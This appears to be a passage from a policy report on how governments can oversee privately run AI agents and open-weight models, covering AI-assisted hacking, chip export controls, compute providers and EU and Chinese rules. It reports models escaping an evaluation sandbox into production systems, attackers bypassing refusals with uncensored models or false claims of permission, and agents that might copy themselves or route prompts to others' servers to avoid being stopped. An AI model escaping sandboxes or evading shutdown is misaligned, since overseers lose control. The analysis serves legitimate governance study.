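An experiment with the Firefox browser gives some reason for concern. Firefox's source code is public, so a security fix can appear there before users receive the update. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. One attack could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a website set up for the attack. As Lambert notes, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, so finding the flaw is only one of several steps.

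### Are attackers using local models?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provides the most direct official evidence. On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This shows that attackers use open models, but not how many do. They may not run the models on their own machines, since many companies sell access to open models over the internet.

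Only three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026). Both statements can be right, because organisations often report attacks weeks after they happen. They also show how quickly a claim that nothing has happened can go out of date.

The NCSC named Artex, a hacking harness that works with any language model, as the framework getting the most attention. A Chinese security engineer published it in summer 2026. The FBI says some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The bureau's alert, reprinted in the Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

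The developer removed Artex from GitHub in October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition continued to spread, according to Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that 8,427 Artex control panels were exposed to the internet between June and late November, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate security testers, but removing the original did not stop people from installing Artex. Removing a popular set of weights from a download site would probably work no better.

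Counting control panels also does not show where the models run. One Artex user may run GLM-5.3 on a machine in a spare room while another uses a stolen Claude key, and their victims may see much the same traffic.

Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected prompt logs that attackers had left on their own machines while using tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, describes one attacker who gave up on a model that refused and finished the job with an uncensored version. But these tools mostly use hosted models, so the sample would miss most attackers who work entirely offline.

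Suppose attackers run 100 AI-assisted campaigns in a year, half with hosted models and half with local ones. Vendors have logs, so investigators identify the model in 40 per cent of the hosted cases. They identify it in only 2 per cent of the local ones, when someone seizes a computer or an attacker makes a mistake. On average, the public would hear of 20 hosted cases and one local case. The chance of hearing of no local cases would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. These percentages are invented, but any large gap in detection would make attacks with local models seem much rarer than they are.

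It is also possible that local misuse really is rare. Biasini found that hosted models' safeguards gave little protection. Most attackers claimed to have permission, and the model complied. An attacker who can get a better model to help for the price of a subscription has little reason to buy a server. That could change as vendors improve their safeguards. If Astra's higher refusal rate holds up outside OpenAI's tests, it will protect OpenAI's service but also give attackers a stronger reason to move to models they can run privately.

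### Agents without an owner

An agent can also keep running with no responsible person deciding what it does. A hobbyist might set one up on a rented server, arrange automatic payment, and then forget about it or die. A criminal might install an agent on a hijacked office computer and then go to prison. In a more speculative case, an agent might copy itself to another machine without anyone telling it to.

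If the weights are on the same machine as the rest of the agent, the last party able to stop it is whoever holds that machine. This may be a hosting company, a landlord or an office whose computer was hijacked, and they may not know the agent exists. A bank that notices the agent's attempts to log in can block them, and an internet provider can disconnect the machine, but neither can end the program. A disconnected agent can do little harm outside the building, but it could resume if someone reconnected it.

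The holder usually needs an outside complaint that gives a network address and a time. A hosting company with a staffed complaints desk could then suspend the server within an hour. Someone at home may ignore the message or not understand it. Thousands of open model servers stayed online for months without an update, which suggests that many machines get very little attention.

Oversight is harder when an agent can copy itself to other machines. At four bits, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB, which can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two minutes. Sending Ergo over the same connection would take about 73 minutes, and the destination would need at least 550 GB of memory. Large models therefore cannot spread easily among home computers. Smaller ones could, but they are less capable of breaking into new machines. An agent could avoid this problem by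 moving only a small harness, which would send its prompts to somebody else's unprotected model server. The holder of that server could then stop the agent, even if they had never had its software.

There is little public evidence of ownerless agents so far. The nearest events involved agents whose operators were easy to identify. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the sandbox of an evaluation for which the company had deliberately relaxed their safeguards. According to Biasini, they combined several real flaws to break into production systems. Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, also disclosed the incident. Martin (2026) adds in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These agents still relied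 on their developers for inference, so the developers could stop them. An open-weight agent with similar skills might be able to copy its model to other machines.

### The case for private use

Most people who run an agent in private have legitimate reasons. A therapist may want help with session notes that no outside company should read. A law-abiding person may not want a company to keep a record of their medical worries or their plans to leave a job. A vendor that monitors prompts reads everyone's work to find the few people who misuse the model. Ansari notes that this affects privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

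A private copy also keeps working when the vendor's service is unavailable. OpenClaw owners lost the use of their Claude subscriptions when Anthropic changed a setting, and a customer in an unsupported country can lose access altogether. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server can keep using it through an internet outage, a vendor's bankruptcy or a trade dispute. It can also keep the version it has tested instead of adapting every time a vendor retires one.

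Researchers need open weights to look inside a model for planted behaviour, retrain it to see what changes, or repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which a hosted service does not allow. For defenders, *Local LLMs for Cybersecurity* (Aleinikov, 2026) recommends local models to keep security analysis on an organisation's own infrastructure. This analysis involves malware samples and details of unrepaired flaws, which a vendor's classifier may block and a company would rather not share. Lambert sees open models as a source of balance, since the small firms that attackers target can use them too.

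The argument from power is probably the hardest to dismiss. If everyone depends on a few vendors, those vendors decide what people may ask, and a government can put pressure on them instead of on millions of individuals. Monitoring that catches fraudsters can also be used to catch dissidents in some countries. A journalist investigating a minister would have good reason to keep an agent's logs at home, especially where the minister controls the courts.

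But private custody protects governments as well as their critics. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and the company could at least object, negotiate and go to court over those terms. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own servers does not have to negotiate with a vendor, and its citizens may never find out that it is using the model for surveillance.

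Not all of these benefits require the most capable models. A model that fits on a DGX Spark can already sort a therapist's notes or search a journalist's documents, and it adds little to what a criminal can do. The disagreement is mainly about the few most capable open models, which now include GLM-5.3 and may include something like GPT-6.2 Astra by next summer. If developers stopped releasing such weights, smaller firms and researchers would lose real benefits, and defenders would lose a tool that attackers might still steal. But a developer who waits six months can still publish the weights, while publishing too early cannot be undone. That is a reasonable argument for testing the most capable models thoroughly before release, but a much weaker one for restricting the models that people already run at home.

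## What governments can still reach when agents run in private

A government cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded. But a private agent needs chips to run on, and it usually acts through websites, banks and mail servers that belong to other people. A court can also fine its owner. Laws can therefore still limit how many agents someone runs and where those agents can act, even if no official can see their prompts.

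### Export controls

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and since 2022 they have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell the best ones to China. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes export controls as the most fully developed way to enforce AI rules through hardware. The controls work because very few companies can make such chips. Taiwan's TSMC dominates, and only Samsung and Intel compete with it at the most advanced level.

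The seller has to find out who is behind each order. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so it applies even if a Chinese company wants the chips for an office in Malaysia. The requirement dates from 2023, but some sellers may have thought it had lapsed in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing a related rule. investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026) cites one industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips may have gone out before the Commerce Department clarified the matter a year later. Quartz (2026) reports that the shipments may have included Nvidia's high-end Blackwell chips.

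One anonymous source is weak evidence for the number, but even 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. Governments use export controls mainly to slow the training of new models, which can take tens of thousands of chips working together. The controls do much less to stop someone from running a finished model, because that may take only one eight-chip server.

The United States also loosens export controls when it wants the sales. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the conditions include testing by an independent American laboratory and safeguards on who uses the chips remotely. Eight H200s together have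 about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, twice what Amazon's Ergo needs at four bits per parameter.

Other chips leave illegally. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that in March the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. That would buy about 5,000 servers at $500,000 each. The Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report such smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

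### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some way to tell whether exported AI chips have ended up in a forbidden country. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the main options: inspections at the buyer's site, a certificate from an American company that still controls the chips, or a location check over the internet. The Commerce Department could also accept other methods.

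In a location check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

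Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a trusted server in Singapore. If a chip replies to the server within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply proves little, since a congested network also causes delays, but a buyer who cheats can only make the chip seem farther away.

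That assumes the secret key is still in the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key, as researchers have done with server processors, could leave it on a computer in Kuala Lumpur and take the chip to Shenzhen. An air-gapped chip can't respond at all, so the government has to send someone to find out whether it is in China, in storage or broken.

Ansari nevertheless rates software location checks as achievable in the near term. By one estimate, setting up and running them with a few dozen trusted servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia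 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the new feature would give attackers another way in. This worry is reasonable given the record of flaws in server firmware, although a function that only signs a number gives an attacker less to work with than one that accepts commands. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says location checks protect privacy, and they do reveal far less than reading an agent's prompts would. But a register of every advanced chip's location would also show the American government how much computing power other countries have, and those countries may object.

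Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler could move the chips back before the inspectors arrive.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that by July, senators expected to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill in November. The committee's version of the chip bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not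 affect an American who runs an agent at home.

### Switching a chip off from a distance

A location check can reveal that a chip has been smuggled, but it can't stop the chip from running. Some researchers therefore propose chips that need a signed licence from a regulator and slow down when it expires. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal speed, so an hour's work would take more than four days. This would work even on an air-gapped machine, because the chip slows down unless someone brings it a new licence.

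No such chips exist yet. Developing them could take 18 months to four years, and another four years might pass before they were common. Existing chips would keep working without a licence.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a back door, citing calls in America for tracking features. Nvidia denied it, and in August its security chief, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit.

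Nvidia's denial served its interests, since it wanted to keep selling to China, but the security argument is sound. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could license forbidden chips, and someone who blocked renewals could slow down hospitals and power companies in friendly countries. Ansari thinks the main obstacle is political, because many countries would refuse to buy chips that the US government could disable. Requiring several governments to agree before disabling a chip might reassure them, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. The threat of a kill switch also gives China another reason to build its own chips.

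### Companies that rent out machines

Someone who can't buy a large server can rent one from a compute provider, and a government can deal with a few large providers more easily than with all their customers. In a 2024 paper, *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for these companies.

| Role | General task | What it could mean for a private agent |
|---|---|---|
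| Securer | Protect machines and the models on them | Make it harder to steal weights or hijack a server |
| Record-keeper | Keep records of customers and their usage | Tell investigators who rented a machine at a given time |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and claims | Turn away a customer with a false name |
| Enforcer | Limit or suspend customers who break the rules | Shut down the server and preserve its disk for the police |

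Providers already collect much of the necessary information in order to bill their customers. They know how many accelerators each customer uses and for how long, and how much data the machines send. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to hide what they are doing.

An agent's purpose is harder to work out. A customer who rents eight accelerators for 30 days uses 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 chip-hours, whether the agent answers patients' questions or writes phishing emails. If each accelerator performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the month's total is about 2 × 10²² operations, or a five-hundredth of the training compute above which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. A provider looking for very large jobs would not notice this customer.

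To learn what a customer is using a machine for, the provider would have to read the machine's disk or memory. Contracts and privacy law generally restrict this, and confidential computing is designed to make it impossible. So the provider usually has to wait for a victim to complain. Even then, a customer who used a stolen card and a false name may be hard to find.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The US government took up identity checks again in November 2026 because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy.

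The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of smuggling, although American companies there are largely exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the new licences.

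It is too early to know how well the rule works. The department can threaten to cut off a data centre's supply of chips, which should matter to any company that wants to grow. But the rule targets companies that train large models, and someone who rents a single server for an agent probably does not use a "significant" amount of compute. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would also let the department control remote access itself, including access from abroad to machines in the United States.

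Customers can also divide their work among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have split the training of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, into 58 jobs, each too small to attract attention. An agent's owner rarely needs to do this. Lowering the threshold to include single servers would require providers to check the identities of students, small businesses and journalists, and to keep records that a thief or an oppressive government could misuse.

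### Download sites and licences

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, mainly Hugging Face. These sites can remove a model or require users to log in and accept conditions before downloading it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires such sites to respond to reports of illegal content, but publishing a model that is good at hacking is not generally illegal.

Removing a model after its release does little to stop it from spreading. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a large language model. Within about a week, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them. Checksums make this sharing easier because people can use them to confirm that a stranger's copy is identical to the original.

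File size does little to stop people from downloading models. Even Kimi K3, at four bits per parameter, downloads in a little over three hours on a one-gigabit connection. Taking a model down may still discourage casual users and make it harder to find versions that run well on cheap hardware, but the hacking framework Artex kept spreading after its developer removed it from GitHub.

The United States put Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, on its trade blacklist in January 2025. This export control restricts what others may sell to Zhipu, but people elsewhere can still download its models.

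Developers can also set conditions in a licence. Some licences allow almost any use, while Meta's Llama licences prohibit illegal and harmful uses. A company with customers and a legal department will usually take such conditions seriously, because the developer can sue. The threat of a suit for breach of contract is unlikely to deter a ransomware gang, whose members have already accepted the risk of prison.

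Governments therefore have the most influence before a model's release, when they can still ask a developer to test it or delay publication. They need the cooperation of the country where the developer works. Ansari's *Beyond Training* also reports an argument that limiting access to open weights only moves the risk elsewhere unless governments control the hardware too.

### Websites, banks and registries

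An agent that books a flight has to deal with an airline and a bank wherever its model runs. Both can ask it to identify itself without knowing where the machine is.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues propose shared systems outside the agent that would link its actions to a responsible person, control how it deals with others, and help people detect and undo harm. An agent could carry an ID that shows websites who is responsible for it and which safety tests it has passed. If it booked 500 hotel rooms by mistake, the hotel could use the ID to contact the owner and follow a standard procedure to cancel the bookings. Websites could also provide separate channels for agents, so they could block a faulty agent without disrupting human visitors.

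Companies have mostly adopted the parts that help them do business. In 2025, the internet company Cloudflare began supporting a method in which an agent signs each request with a secret key and the website checks the signature using a matching published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. Visa and Mastercard introduced systems that let shops recognise an agent acting for a cardholder. Shared procedures for undoing an agent's mistakes have developed more slowly, perhaps because no company profits from them directly.

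A shop can trust a signature from OpenAI because it knows the company. The owner of an OpenClaw agent can create a signing key at home, but the shop has no reason to trust it. If websites accept only agents from well-known vendors, people who host their own may lose access to much of the web even though they have done nothing wrong. Independent organisations could vouch for private owners, but those organisations would hold some of the power that the owners wanted to take back from vendors.

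Dishonest agents can also pretend to be people. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same access as the user. Sites that want to exclude disguised agents have to look for suspicious behaviour, and they will often challenge real people by mistake.

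Suppose a site has a million visitors a day, of whom 10,000 are disguised agents. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the people. It flags 9,000 agents and 19,800 people, so more than two-thirds of the visitors the site challenges are human. A picture puzzle would be a nuisance to them, but a demand for a passport would force thousands of people a day to give up their privacy or leave.

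Banks are in a better position because the law already requires them to identify their customers. An agent that uses its owner's account acts in the owner's name, and a bank that suspects fraud can freeze the account. Criminals get around this by using accounts in other people's names or cryptocurrency, though converting large amounts of cryptocurrency into ordinary money usually requires a regulated exchange. Bank controls are less effective against spies, who want information rather than money.

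Domain registries, which assign web addresses, can also help. EU law requires them to keep accurate records of who registers each address and to have procedures for checking them. An agent that builds a fake bank website needs an address for it, and the registry can suspend that address even if the name on record is false. But the agent can register another, so suspension mainly makes fraud slower and more expensive.

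### What the EU asks of deployers

The EU AI Act imposes duties directly on deployers, including a plumber whose agent answers customers. The definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist whose agent sorts family photographs.

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose falls within one of eight areas, which include education, employment and the justice system. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Despite these failures, an agent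 like this would probably not be high-risk.

If a firm uses OpenClaw with an open-weight model on its own server to screen job applicants, the Act does treat that use as high-risk. The firm must assign a competent person to oversee the agent, tell the applicants about it and report serious incidents. It must also keep any of the agent's logs under its control for at least six months, which here means all of them because the firm hosts everything itself.

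The firm may have further duties because OpenClaw's developers did not design it for recruitment. Under the Act, someone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The firm would then have to manage the risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before using it. Few small firms could do this for software that outside developers update every week.

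The Act's exemptions for open-source software don't help the firm much. One covers people who release free and open-source AI systems, unless the system is high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules. Another exempts developers of open-weight models from some technical documentation, unless their models pose systemic risk. A deployer that uses open-source software still has its own duties.

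None of the high-risk duties apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. After those dates, a firm that neglects its duties could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

An authority first has to learn that the agent exists, most likely from rejected applicants or the firm's employees. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the money and technical expertise to supervise agents well, and they argue that occasional checks are poorly suited to systems that act on their own for long periods. An inspector can ask a self-hosting firm for its logs but may have trouble telling whether the firm has deleted any.

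### China's limits on OpenClaw

China has regulated the machine's user more directly. In February 2026, its industry ministry warned that badly configured OpenClaw agents could expose their owners to attacks and data leaks. In March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some employees had to report existing installations so that their employers could check and possibly remove them.

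The state can enforce such a rule fairly easily because it is the employer and owns the computers. Its technicians can search each machine for the program without asking a vendor or a court. But an employee can run an agent at home and send it work documents, and a simple search may miss a renamed copy on an office computer.

The limits were narrower than a general ban. At about the same time, some local governments were offering subsidies to businesses that built on OpenClaw, and many OpenClaw agents ran on Chinese companies' cloud servers. The authorities apparently wanted the economic benefits of private agents without the risk of one leaking state documents. Any large employer could adopt the same policy, but extending it to private homes would take far more inspectors and far more intrusive powers.

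### A hobbyist, a firm and a hostile state

The same measures affect different owners very differently.

| Measure | Hobbyist at home | Firm with its own server | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Little effect on ordinary graphics cards | Some effect when it buys servers abroad | Can limit the number of agents |
| Duties on compute providers | None unless they rent | None unless it rents | Little, since it can use its own data centres or front companies |
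| Download sites and licences | Can delay access | Licence enforceable in court | Almost none |
| Identification by outside services | Can block the agent or trace its owner | Strong, since it needs banks and customers | Weak, since it can issue real documents to invented people |
| Deployer duties | Mostly exempt | Strong | None |

The firm is the easiest to reach because it has a registered address, a bank account and a reputation to lose. It is also more likely than a criminal to obey the rules without an inspection. Strict duties may therefore fall mainly on firms that would have been careful anyway. Such duties are still worthwhile where a careless firm can do serious harm, for instance by letting an untested agent reject job applicants.

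Searching hobbyists' homes for misuse would be expensive and intrusive. Suppose a million households run private agents and 100 of them use one for serious crime. Inspectors who chose homes at random would have to search about 10,000 on average to find one offender. If the police instead wait until a bank reports a fraudulent payment or a victim reports an attack, they can seek a warrant for one home. They would arrive after the harm, but they would not have to intrude on the other 9,999 households.

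Fines and warrants don't work against a hostile state, and its own officials run the download sites and registries on its territory. Other countries can defend their networks and try to limit its supply of chips. A state with 5,000 smuggled servers, each running 50 agents, could operate 250,000 agents at once. Export controls that stopped half the servers would leave it with 125,000 agents. That would still be a serious threat, but the state would have to choose its targets more carefully, and defenders would face fewer attacks.
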